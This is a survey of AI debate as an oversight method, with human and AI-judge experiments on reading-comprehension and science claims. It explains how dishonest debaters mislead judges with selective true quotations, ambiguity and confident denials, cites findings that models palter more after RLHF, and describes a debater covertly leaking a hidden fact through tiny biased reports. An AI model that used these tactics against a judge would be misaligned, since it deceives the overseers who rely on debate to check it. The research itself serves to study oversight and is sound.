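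In this example, two short passages are enough to answer the question. If the question were whether Dell is loyal to the captain, the answer might depend on dozens of small remarks, and no single quotation would correct a misleading one.

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception by language models, classifies accurate quotations used out of context as "pragmatic distortion". It distinguishes this from making up sources and from hiding where information came from.

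### How people judge misleading truths

Psychologists call this paltering. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, define it as "the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression". They distinguish it from lying by omission, which is staying silent about something relevant, and from lying by commission, which is saying something false.

In one example, a recruiter interviews ten people for a job and finds only Claire suitable. While negotiating her salary, the recruiter tells her that more than 100 people applied and that the ten interviewed had the strongest credentials. Both statements are true, but they suggest that someone else could take the job if Claire refuses. The recruiter's statements can create this belief, whereas silence would mislead her only if she already held it.

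Rogers and colleagues ran two pilot studies and six experiments on negotiation. They found that people preferred paltering, which is misleading someone with true statements, to lying, and that it got them similar outcomes. Those who paltered defended themselves by saying that they had told the truth. People who discovered they had been misled this way judged it about as harshly as lying.

If a debate judge reacted the same way, the honest debater would have a good reason to expose a misleading quotation. But the judge has to recognise the deception first, and the dishonest debater will deny it. Paltering also damaged negotiators' reputations, while a debater in a one-off check has no reputation to lose. The judge may be more careful than someone negotiating a salary, though, because it knows from the start that each debater is arguing for one side.

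One of the co-authors, Francesca Gino, has since been accused of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page on where the paper's data came from, reports that three of her four co-authors said she helped collect data for one pilot study but none of the six main experiments, and that the fourth did not know.

Language models palter too, and training on human ratings (RLHF) may encourage it. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found more frequent and more harmful paltering after RLHF. Prompting models to reason step by step before answering also increased paltering.

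### When competition brings out the missing facts

Supporters of debate expect the opponent to supply whatever a debater leaves out. The economists Milgrom and Roberts (1986) studied a similar idea in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*. They asked whether competition between parties who want to influence a decision brings out all the relevant information. In their setting the information is verifiable, so a party can withhold a fact but can't get a false claim accepted.

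They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker reasons strategically and is well informed about the issues and the parties' preferences. Such a decision-maker treats silence as evidence. Suppose a seller has a certificate that rates a product from 0 to 10 and can show it or hide it. If buyers assumed that a hidden certificate had an average rating of 5, every seller with a 6 or more would show theirs. Hidden certificates would then average 2.5, so sellers with a 3, 4 or 5 would show theirs as well. This continues until only sellers with a 0 hide their certificates, and buyers learn every rating.

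An unsophisticated or poorly informed decision-maker can't rely on this reasoning, and Milgrom and Roberts found that competition does not generally make up for those weaknesses. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the decision-maker's need for prior knowledge and strategic thinking. AI debate meets this condition because it is zero-sum, which makes the debaters' interests completely opposed.

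The remaining conditions are harder to meet. A debater must be able to prove the missing fact to the judge. Dell's full sentence can be proved because software can match it to the text. It is much harder to prove that nothing else in the story casts doubt on Dell, since no quotation can show that something is absent. The proof must also fit within the debate, as the feature-revealing model of Kovařík and Carey illustrates.

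The opponent must also have the missing fact. Two copies of one model that have read the same story both have the facts about the captain and the valve. But if a model defends a program it wrote over several weeks, it may have seen failed tests that its opponent did not. Giving the opponent the work log would help if the log is complete.

A debater might also avoid learning inconvenient facts. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) models a sender who investigates in secret and has limited ability to misreport the findings. The receiver is as sceptical as possible and learns everything the sender discovered, but still misses whatever the sender chose not to investigate.

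Finally, the judge must be able to combine the facts once it has them all. A judge who doesn't know what a valve does in a radio may read the sentence about the captain's coat and see no connection. This condition is the most doubtful one in AI debate, because the method is meant for questions that the judge can't work out alone.

### A trusting judge and a sceptical one

How much a judge loses by taking evidence at face value depends on how much evidence the debaters are allowed to show. Suppose ten inspectors have reported on a bridge. Each report has an 80% chance of being favourable if the bridge is sound and a 40% chance if it is unsound. The judge starts with even odds that the bridge is sound, and a debater shows three favourable reports.

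A trusting judge treats these three reports as if they had been drawn at random. Each one doubles the odds that the bridge is sound, so the judge becomes 89% confident. A sceptical judge knows that the debater picked the best three out of ten. Even an unsound bridge gets at least three favourable reports 83% of the time, so this judge's confidence rises only to about 55%. If the debater could have shown all ten reports but showed only three, the sceptical judge concludes that the other seven were unfavourable, which makes the odds about 273 to 1 that the bridge is unsound.

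Suppose there is now an opponent, the bridge is sound, and seven of the ten reports are favourable. If both sides can show everything, even the trusting judge is 83% sure that the bridge is sound. If each side can show only three reports, the judge sees three favourable and three unfavourable. An unfavourable report is stronger evidence, because it is three times as likely for an unsound bridge, so the trusting judge is 77% sure that the bridge is unsound. A sceptical judge who allows for both sides' selection does little better and is still 72% sure that it is unsound, because a sound bridge rarely gets three unfavourable reports.

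The honest debater could instead say that seven of the ten reports are favourable and challenge its opponent to deny it. This takes one sentence, and the judge can check the count if the opponent disputes it. Such a summary is the honest side's best reply to selective evidence when the evidence is easy to count, but evidence about the mood of a story or the quality of a design is not easy to count.

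Scepticism also requires the judge to know what the debater could have shown. If there might be only three reports, a judge who sees three cannot tell whether the debater is hiding others. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, another economic analysis of disclosure, compares cases with and without this kind of uncertainty about what the sender knows, and constructs equilibria with full disclosure for the cases without it. Word limits create a similar problem in debate, because the judge cannot tell whether a debater left out evidence to hide it or because it ran out of space.

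### A debate about what the facts imply

Barnes, Christiano and their team describe dishonest debaters in their physics debates who broke a problem down in the wrong way, then made claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer within that framework. The honest side seemed to do worse when it spent the debate attacking this framework than when it presented its own case. This was one reason for the rule that both debaters must build an argument and may attack the other's.

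Splitting debates into rounds made true but misleading claims harder to counter. The honest debater had to choose one of its opponent's claims as the subject of the next round. If all the claims were true, the honest debater would lose that round whichever claim it chose.

Barnes and Christiano therefore added to each round the question of which answer is better, given everything the debaters have said in that round. They call this a meta-debate. In the radio example, the honest debater accepts all three quotations and disputes this question instead. The next round is about whether the night alone with the radio, the solder and "I did it" point to sabotage, and the honest debater can use its whole allowance to show that they point to a repair.

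This lets the honest debater object, but the judge still has to decide what the evidence implies. That can be as hard as the original question, and the dishonest debater can again answer with selected true statements. The remedy works best when the implication breaks down into smaller claims that the judge can settle, such as what Dell said next. It helps less when the conclusion depends on weighing many facts, none of which is decisive. Barnes and Christiano published no figures on how often the extra question changed a verdict.

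### Questioning a copy of the opponent

A statement can also mislead because it has two meanings. Barnes and colleagues describe an ambiguous claim X that is meant to support a conclusion Y. On one reading X is true but doesn't imply Y, and on the other it implies Y but is false. This problem led the team to cross-examination.

In one physics debate, the dishonest debater argues that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. The honest debater asks an earlier copy of its opponent, which doesn't know what attack is coming, whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air. If the copy says it means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the conclusion, because the ice can displace more water while the total stays the same. If the copy says it includes the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that the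 iceberg sinks lower, because the air escapes instead of sinking.

The questioning happens outside the main debate and takes almost none of the judge's time. Each question and answer is limited to 200 characters, and the questioner can ask several times and show the judge whichever answer it likes. If a debater's answers contradict each other, the questioner can quote the contradiction.

The same method would work on Dell's confession. The honest debater asks what Dell meant by "I did it", so the copy has to state what it had only implied. If it answers that he meant sabotage, the next line of the story refutes it. If it answers that he meant the repair, the quotation no longer supports the case against him.

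However, the answer to a direct question may itself be true but misleading. Rogers and colleagues open with a 1998 interview in which Jim Lehrer asked President Clinton whether he "had" no sexual relationship with Monica Lewinsky. Clinton replied that "there is not a sexual relationship", which was true because the relationship had ended months earlier. Many viewers missed the change from past to present tense. A debater that notices such a change can ask the question again.

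Barnes and colleagues thought that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat cross-examination. They hoped the honest debater could show the judge that its opponent had refused to answer, and argued that a debater who won't commit to a claim shouldn't be able to use it later. A reader pointed out that a dishonest debater could also use cross-examination against an honest one, by asking something so obscure that two copies of the honest debater would disagree. Training is also difficult because the rules reward a debater for being unpredictable to its opponent, which is a copy of itself, while staying consistent with its own earlier copies. Barnes and colleagues suspected that this game has no stable solution.

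### When checking facts makes the verdict worse

Letting the judge verify claims may backfire as a defence against a dishonest debater if the judge can check only a few. One person's informal experiment, published as a forum post in 2026, points this way. Two copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about three fictional worlds. They could read a page-long description of the world, but the judge could not. They debated each question three times, for 318 debates in all, and each debate had three rounds.

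The judge, either the same 70-billion-parameter model or the smaller Llama 3 8B, then read the transcript. It could ask another copy of the larger model about a set number of factual claims. That copy had the description and was supposed to answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table shows the share of debates that the dishonest side won.

| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks | 20 checks |
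|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not tested |

With two checks, the larger judge got about 30 debates wrong instead of six, though the transcripts were the same. The figure for 20 checks comes from only 39 debates, so the true error rate could be several per cent.

The experimenter read the debates in which checking had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and found two main causes. One was that the checker rejected a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater, which happened in about 60% of the larger judge's cases. For example, the judge asked whether the text stated that one party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but not whether anyone disputed it, and the checker answered "no" when it should have answered "not addressed".

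The other cause, which accounted for about 80% of the smaller judge's cases, is closer to misleading selection. The judge checked a statement by the dishonest debater that was true but irrelevant and received a "yes". This made the debater look reliable, and the judge took it as support for the whole case.

The experimenter considered the first cause more a flaw in the design than a weakness of debate, and noted that the second was already much rarer in the larger model. Both models are much weaker than the best models of 2026, nobody has reviewed or repeated the work, and an AI model wrote the questions and the answer key. The debaters also weren't told to make only true statements, so the experiment doesn't measure how well a debater can mislead just by choosing which true statements to make. Its most useful finding is that a judge needs to choose what to check, and a debater could learn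 to offer true claims that the judge is likely to check.

### Honest moves with a second aim

A debater can also choose true statements to influence something other than the verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debater that must show that a bridge is unsafe and also tries to make the judge think that neglected maintenance caused the damage. It can win honestly while favouring evidence that hints at neglect. The judge then reaches the correct verdict on safety but also forms a view about the cause of the damage, which nobody debated.

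The mathematical version uses the rules of doubly-efficient debate. One debater reports a probability for each step of a computation, and the other challenges inaccurate reports. The first debater knows a hidden fact with two possible values, and shifts every report slightly up for one value and slightly down for the other. The rules have to tolerate small errors because honest debaters estimate these probabilities from samples.

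Holland and colleagues prove that shifts smaller than 1/(16*d*) hardly affect the debater's chance of winning, where *d* is at least 150 and grows with the computation's sensitivity to errors. At *d* = 150 the limit is about 0.04 percentage points. The leaked information grows with the number of steps times the square of the shift, so ignoring constant factors, revealing most of the hidden fact with shifts of this size would take about six million steps.

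As a partial remedy, they let the opponent add up the deviations over the last *W* steps, which exposes a persistent shift of 1/(*d*√*W*) or more. At 256 steps, this threshold equals the shift that the debater could already make without being caught, so only longer windows restrict the debater further. In their proof, an unbiased debater with a correct claim still wins at least 60% of the time, and a debater with a detectable shift wins at most one time in 150. The remedy requires the judge to do more checking.

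These results are only indirect evidence about whether a wrong answer can win. The attack is designed to leave the verdict correct, and it uses tiny inaccuracies rather than selected true statements. Holland and colleagues also measure how much the debate reveals about the hidden fact, not whether it makes the judge believe something false. They mention a way to measure false beliefs but don't analyse it.

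An example in their appendix is closer to misleading selection. A program has to find any one of several marked items in a list. It can signal a hidden fact through its choice of item by searching one half of the list slightly more often, even though every answer it gives is correct.

The judge would risk a wrong verdict if it carried its impression into another debate. Suppose the town council decides that the bridge is unsafe and next asks who should pay for the repairs. A councillor who heard the first debate may already blame the maintenance contractor. An honest debater defending the contractor would then have to undo a belief that came from accurate evidence about a different question.

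## What human judges do when they hear both sides

All the tactics described so far could defeat debate, but only experiments can show how often people fall for them. The experiments from 2022 to 2024 are now mostly of historical interest, because the debaters were either people or models far weaker than those of 2026.

### Arguments that didn't help

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested the simplest kind of debate, in which each side makes one argument and nobody replies. They hired 14 experienced writers to read science-fiction stories from the QuALITY dataset and argue for the right or the wrong answer to questions about them. Each argument had up to 500 characters and came with one to three quotations. Because wrong answers are harder to defend, writers earned 50 cents when a judge chose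 a wrong answer they had argued for and 10 cents when a judge chose a right answer they had argued for.

The 194 judges had 90 seconds per question and could always see the whole story. On about half of the questions, they were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% when they also saw quotations, and 71.7% when they saw both quotations and arguments. Results on the other questions were similar. Quotations improved accuracy, but adding arguments did not improve it further.

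Of 91 judges surveyed, 51 said they had used the arguments and 21 said they had ignored them, some because the arguments had misled them before. Neither group was more accurate. Judges were about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose an answer for every ten extra words in its defence. Right and wrong answers had equally long defences, so the bias towards length favoured neither side, but a debater who knew about it could have exploited it.

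A follow-up study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), tested whether the arguments had failed because nobody answered them. Writers added counter-arguments to the existing arguments. The judges, the 16 best performers from a pilot, had five minutes per decision and could abstain. With only a weak incentive to abstain, they were right 74.8% of the time without arguments and 72.2% with arguments and counter-arguments. They were wrong 17.5% of the time without them and 20.7% with them, a difference small enough to be chance. With a stronger incentive to abstain, the two error rates were almost identical.

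Parrish and colleagues also read a sample of the arguments. When the answer depended on a plain fact, the dishonest writers were at a clear disadvantage. They took facts out of context or lied, while the honest writers pointed to the fact. On questions of interpretation, such as the mood of a story, the two sides seemed more evenly matched.

A judge who can search the story doesn't have to rely on the debaters. These null results are therefore weak evidence about supervising a system that knows far more than its supervisor.

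### Skilled debaters and a hidden story

In 2023, Michael and colleagues hid the story being debated from the judge. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Debaters wrote up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotations that software verified as genuine. The judge could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to end the debate.

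A judge's score was log₂ *p*, where *p* was the final probability they gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each time they continued the debate. A judge who gave the correct answer 90% lost about 0.15 points, and one who gave it 10% lost about 3.3, so the formula heavily penalized confident mistakes. Debaters scored higher the more probable the judge considered their answer, and honest and dishonest debaters had separate leaderboards.

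Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, in which a consultant argued without an opponent. The highest achievable accuracy was probably about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong answer key. Debates took fewer rounds (an average of 2.7, versus 4.0 for consultancies) and revealed only 3.5% of the story. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time.

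The ten-point advantage is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.04), and the comparison wasn't perfectly controlled. Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 but introduced consultancy only in June, and the group of participants changed over those months.

Michael and colleagues also had GPT-4 play the debaters. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies, so having an opponent made no detectable difference. GPT-4 was bad at both roles. About a third of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. When it was a consultant, judges were right more often if it defended the wrong answer (87%) than if it defended the right one (74%). Michael and colleagues interpret the comparison between GPT-4 and skilled people as a sign that better debaters make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate.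 But judges' accuracy did not differ detectably between GPT-4's debates and the human ones.

### How those judges went wrong

Michael and colleagues read every human debate and consultancy that ended in a wrong verdict and recorded the causes. One verdict could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%. The table leaves out the rarer causes.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Debates | Consultancies |
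|---|---|---|
| Honest side didn't present important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
| Dishonest side played to a false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Honest side didn't respond to its opponent | 21% | 0% |
| Judge misread the question | 17% | 4% |
| Judge relied on superficial behaviour | 13% | 8% |
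| Rhetoric and style swayed the judge | 8% | 8% |
| Judge couldn't get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | – | 52% |

There were only about 24 wrong verdicts in debates, so one case changes a figure by about four percentage points.

Most of these mistakes happened because the honest debater failed to use evidence from the story or the judge wasn't paying attention, and required no special trick from the dishonest debater. The dishonest debater came closest to exploiting the judge by playing to a false intuition, which contributed to more than a quarter of the errors. In another 8% of the debates that went wrong, the judge changed their mind and ended the debate at once, so nobody could answer the argument that had swayed them. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring another round in such cases.

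Honest debaters often missed useful evidence. The researchers consider this encouraging because more skill should fix it, but they concede that dishonest debaters would become more skilled too. High confidence was also a poor safeguard. Judges who were at least 95% sure after a human debate were right only 88% of the time.

### Language models take over the debating

A year later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found a clear benefit from AI debaters on the same kind of question. The debaters were copies of OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo that wrote 16 versions of each argument. A second model, which hadn't seen the story, picked the version most likely to persuade a judge. Each debater had three turns of 150 words, and software marked which quotations were genuine.

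Khan and colleagues recruited 30 human judges and kept 21, choosing them by how well they agreed with each other and explained their verdicts. The judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. The 88% can't be compared directly with the 84% that Michael and colleagues found for debate, because the judges and questions were different. In both studies, though, judges were ten points more accurate with debate than with consultancy.

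Khan and colleagues were surprised to find that letting the judge question the debaters made no difference to accuracy. The judge's confidence was more useful than in the 2023 study. When they discarded verdicts in which the judge was less than 75% sure, they kept 65% of the questions and accuracy rose to 94%.

Judges in debates again reached wrong verdicts most often because the honest side argued weakly, usually by choosing its quotations badly. In consultancies, they most often erred because they failed to get the key quotations from a dishonest consultant.

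### Why more persuasive debaters led to better verdicts

Khan and colleagues also held a tournament between 20 AI debaters of different strengths. They rated persuasiveness on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 200-point lead means winning about 76% of contests. Each debater had one rating for defending right answers and another for defending wrong ones.

Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the right answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. When copies of the same model debated each other, judges were more accurate if the model was more persuasive, because the gap between its ratings for arguing the right and wrong answers was larger. For example, judges would make fewer mistakes if a model's honest rating rose by 200 points and its dishonest rating by 100, but not if both rose by 100.

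In consultancy, by contrast, making consultants more persuasive helped the dishonest ones more and made judges less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at defending right answers, so dishonest consultants had more room to improve. In debate, the same selection for persuasive arguments also improved the replies.

AI judges decided the debates in which accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive. Human judges reached 88% accuracy with the most persuasive debaters, but that result doesn't show whether they would have done worse with weaker ones. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also found that accuracy grew with debater strength.

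Khan and colleagues call the result weak evidence about what ideal debaters would do. RLHF had given their models a tendency towards honesty, and picking the best of several drafts can't produce a tactic that none of the drafts use. They also expected their results to depend on verified quotations. They wrote that without these, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which its answer was correct.

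### Claims that the judge can't look up

The newest experiment, which Carro and colleagues reported in October 2026, removed the quotations. It had 507 participants. Some judged debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, while others heard from a single consultant or discussed a debate in groups. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. The participants spoke English as their first language and weren't allowed to look anything up.

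Carro and colleagues wanted questions with verifiable answers, on which ordinary people would have some opinion but little knowledge. This ruled out most political controversies. They chose ten scientific and technological topics, including supersonic aircraft, exoplanets, nuclear fusion and images of black holes, and wrote ten pairs of claims about each. They took the true claims from reliable sources and made up false ones of similar length and detail, but no outside expert checked the 100 pairs.

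Each false claim fits a broader misconception. For supersonic aircraft, the misconception is that nobody has built one that flies reliably. In one pair, the true claim is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false claim is that the country funded exploratory research and then gave up because commercial flights weren't viable. About half of the participants held the misconception about their topic, and Carro and colleagues randomly removed some responses where necessary to keep that balance.

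In the main debate group, 38 of 92 people (41.3%) chose the true claim before the debate and 53 (57.6%) did so afterwards. The debate corrected 19 people and misled four. In the consultancy group, 41 of 80 were right before and 39 after, with 16 corrected and 18 misled. The consultants still raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale. This fits *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), in which people with little initial confidence found true and false claims equally persuasive when a single AI system argued for them.

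### What a starting point below chance implies

At first, only 41.3% of people chose the true claim, which is below the 50% expected from guessing and suggests that false beliefs led people towards the wrong answer. Among the 45 people who held the general misconception, only 20% chose the true claim at first, compared with 62% of the other 47.

Low initial accuracy also makes improvement easier. If the debate had just confused everyone into guessing, accuracy would still have risen from 41.3% to about 50%, more than half of the reported gain. The final 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing, since 92 coin tosses would produce at least 53 heads about 9% of the time. Carro and colleagues note that their participants gained more, but also started lower, than those in Rahman and colleagues' *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which used debates about COVID-19 and climate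 claims.

The changes of mind are better evidence that the debates were informative. Of the people who started out wrong, 35% switched, compared with 11% of those who started out right. If the debates had only confused people, both groups should have switched at about the same rate, although some of those who started out right may have known the answer and so had less reason to switch.

Two other groups read debates in the same way before discussing them. They started near 50% and gained 11 and 4 percentage points, but neither gain was statistically significant. Across all three groups, 48.5% of the 324 people were right before the debate and 58.6% were right after it. Fifty-eight people switched to the right answer and 25 switched to the wrong one. Guessing would produce a final result this good only about one time in a thousand, so the benefit is probably real, but it is closer to ten points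 than to sixteen.

The dishonest debater still won 41% of these verdicts, compared with 12% in Khan and colleagues' human debates. This may be partly because the judge could not check a flat denial. In a debate on supersonic flight, the honest side pointed out that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976. The other side answered that "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist". The honest debater had found the error and explained it clearly, but a judge who had never heard of Concorde could only compare one assertion with another. Khan and colleagues had predicted something close to this for debates without verified quotations.

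Prior belief also mattered. In the main group, 70% of the people without the misconception chose the true claim after the debate, compared with 44% of those who held it.

Combining several people's verdicts helped. Carro and colleagues formed groups of three from people who had read the same debate and counted their votes. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and to 65.3% when more confident people's votes counted for more. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy. Those who discussed a debate were right 63.0% of the time beforehand and 62.2% afterward.

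### The same debates before AI judges

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to AI models, whose results varied widely. The table shows how often models that weren't told what to believe chose the true claim.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
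| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma, a small open model, were statistically significant. Two other small open models also got worse, though not significantly.

The title of the study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, refers to improvement, not final accuracy. Most of the larger models were right far more often than people, both before and after the debate, probably because the facts were in their training data. They therefore had less room to improve. Gemma, by contrast, began with a fair amount of knowledge, but the debate reduced its accuracy to no better than guessing.

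To give the models false beliefs like those of the human participants, Carro and colleagues wrote general beliefs, half true and half false, into the models' instructions. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%, but did not raise Claude Sonnet 4's. The researchers had instructed the models both to argue from the assigned belief and to abandon it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so some models may have been choosing between two instructions instead of revising their beliefs.

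These results don't contradict those of Khan and colleagues, whose AI judges improved from 48% to 76% accuracy with debate. Those judges couldn't have known what was in the story, so the debaters had new information to give them.

### Why these studies did not run into obfuscation

Obfuscated arguments had defeated the 2020 physics debates, but Michael and colleagues wrote, "We don't observe obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem in our setting." They do blame consultants in their abstract for "obfuscating the relevant evidence", but by this they mean withholding a passage from the judge, which an opponent who has read the story can correct.

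An obfuscated argument needs an error that neither debater can locate. Physics debaters had no source text to search, but both debaters in the reading experiments had the complete story and could look for the passage that contradicted a false claim. Software then confirmed for the judge that the passage was in the story.

The arguments were also small. Carro and colleagues' debaters wrote at most 300 words each and Khan and colleagues' at most 450, which leaves room for perhaps one or two dozen substantial claims, few enough for an opponent to go through one by one. The physics debaters also wrote short statements, but these were parts of a much larger argument that nobody wrote out in full. Michael and colleagues mention, among other differences between the two projects, that the physics debates branched and had no questions from the judge and no quotations.

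The debaters' motives also differed. Barnes's team built obfuscated arguments on purpose to try to beat its own rules. Michael and colleagues' debaters competed for a place on a leaderboard, using the habits of ordinary debating. Khan and colleagues selected among drafts that GPT-4-Turbo already tended to write, and Carro and colleagues only gave Opus 4.5 instructions. Nobody trained these debaters over thousands of debates to find whichever arguments win. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters may have missed a strong dishonest strategy or given up on it too early.

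Even in the 2023 setting, the evidence against obfuscation being a problem is weak, because it rests on about 24 wrong verdicts. If one wrong verdict in ten came from an obfuscated argument, there would still be about an 8% chance of seeing none in a sample that small. The list of causes also had no category for obfuscated arguments. The closest category, debates too confusing for even an attentive judge to follow, accounted for one case.

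The absence shows that skilled people rarely find the tactic on their own when they argue freely about a short text. Whether it would work if they tried it is still unknown, as is whether it would stay rare on questions where the evidence is a long chain of reasoning. A debater who can win with a misleading quotation or a confident denial also has little reason to build a more elaborate argument.

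## Whether greater debating skill favours the honest side

In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. If this held at every level of skill, debate would become more reliable as AI models improved. But the debaters are usually copies of one model, so any skill that makes the honest side more persuasive is also available to the dishonest side. Greater skill helps the judge only if it strengthens a model's defence of correct answers more than its defence of wrong ones.

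Researchers usually measure this as Khan and colleagues did, by fitting two Elo ratings to each model's wins and losses, *H* for defending correct answers and *D* for defending wrong ones. When two copies of the model debate, the predicted judge accuracy is 1/(1 + 10^((*D* − *H*)/400)). This is 50% when the ratings are equal, 64% when *H* is 100 points higher, and 91% when *H* is 400 points higher.

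Suppose a model has a rating of 1,000 when it argues for correct answers and 900 when it argues for wrong ones, and training adds 400 points to both. The new version beats the old one about nine times in ten, but when it debates itself, the judge is still right only 64% of the time. If training instead adds 400 points to the rating for correct answers and 600 to the rating for wrong ones, judge accuracy falls to 36%.

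### What a rating leaves out

A debater's rating depends only on how often it wins, so it reflects a mix of how well the debater finds errors, explains them and sways the judge by other means. Suppose one debater finds the error in 90% of false arguments but convinces the judge of only half the errors it finds, while another finds half the errors and convinces the judge of 90% of those. Both defeat 45% of false arguments and could have the same rating, as could a third that wins just as often by sounding confident. More mathematical knowledge would help the second debater far more than the first.

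A rating also depends on the judge. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues noticed that two Gemini models acting as judges gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 lower ratings than its general abilities suggested. The researchers suspect the judges favoured debaters from their own model family.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) compared debate results with general capability instead. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to test truthfulness, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters did not. The paper describes the debaters' lack of improvement as expected, because debate is adversarial, and as a hopeful sign that a specialised judge could withstand very persuasive debaters. It assumes that both debaters argue their sides in good faith.

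### Weaker results outside reading comprehension

Khan and colleagues' finding came from debates about stories that the judge couldn't read. Kenton and colleagues tested whether it held more widely, using 128 two-choice questions from each of nine sets. In three sets, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, the judge had the same material as the debaters. Those six covered mathematics, coding, logic, science and general knowledge, and one included images. The main debaters were copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

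Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but its advantage over a judge working alone was much less consistent. When the article was hidden from the judge, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, though all of them did better still when they could read the article themselves. On the text questions without a hidden article, debate made GPT-3.5 more accurate and Gemma 7B less accurate, and did not significantly change Gemini 1.0 Pro's accuracy. Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging copies of itself, did worse with debate than without it.

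Kenton and colleagues also let the debater choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how developers would use debate in training. On the text questions without an article, it chose correctly 84% of the time. Judges in debates were much more likely than judges in consultancies to notice when it chose wrongly, but they also rejected more of its correct answers.

One study of debating skill compared five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that wrote four drafts and submitted the one it considered most persuasive. All five had higher ratings when arguing for correct answers than for wrong ones. When the debaters could read an article that the judge could not, this advantage seemed to grow slightly with skill, and judge accuracy rose. Neither trend was clear on the other text questions.

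These results don't rule out a trend in mathematics or logic. The debaters' ratings were closer together on those questions, which makes any trend harder to detect. The main judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was also at least as capable as every debater and could often work out the answer itself, though tests with Gemini 1.0 Pro as judge gave somewhat similar results. Each debater made only an opening statement, so the ratings did not reflect how well it could answer an opponent.

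The version that chose among four drafts may best indicate what training would do, because it changed only how strongly the model's arguments were optimised to persuade. Its rating rose, but judge accuracy did not rise significantly. Kenton and colleagues call this "a mildly negative sign" for debate as a training method.

A small replication on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, also found no positive link between persuasiveness and accuracy. Debate did only slightly better than consultancy there and often no better than a judge working alone.

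One explanation is that skill helps debaters in different ways in the two settings. When the judge can't see the story, a more skilled debater can find better evidence in it, and the story usually contains better evidence for the correct answer. In mathematics, the judge has already seen the whole problem, so the debaters can offer only reasoning, and a judge too weak to solve the problem may also be too weak to tell good reasoning from bad.

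### Debaters trained by self-play

The models in Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study were instructed to debate but not trained to do so. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), by Arnesen, Rein and Michael at New York University, describes training debaters to win. Anthropic (2023) had also planned to train debaters by self-play, and to train a judge on questions with known answers, but Arnesen and colleagues report that this earlier work did not significantly improve accuracy.

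The debater was a version of Meta's Llama 3 8B. It first learned from transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4, then debated copies of itself about hidden stories. At each turn, it wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued from both. A speech's score was the judge's average final confidence in the debater's answer across the debates that followed from it. Training made the higher-scoring speech more likely. The debater was never told which answer was correct.

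The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, further trained on human verdicts. Before this training, it agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although they were right only half the time.

After training, the debater beat its starting version 82.5% of the time, and judge accuracy on debates between its copies rose by four percentage points. The chance of a gain in accuracy this large arising by luck was less than one in a million. Arnesen and colleagues also trained a consultant, which persuaded the judge 36% of the time before training and about half the time afterwards, but the judge became no more accurate.

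Earlier preliminary results from NYU's Alignment Research Group were less favourable to debate, because accuracy also rose with skill in comparison conditions without debate's distinctive features.

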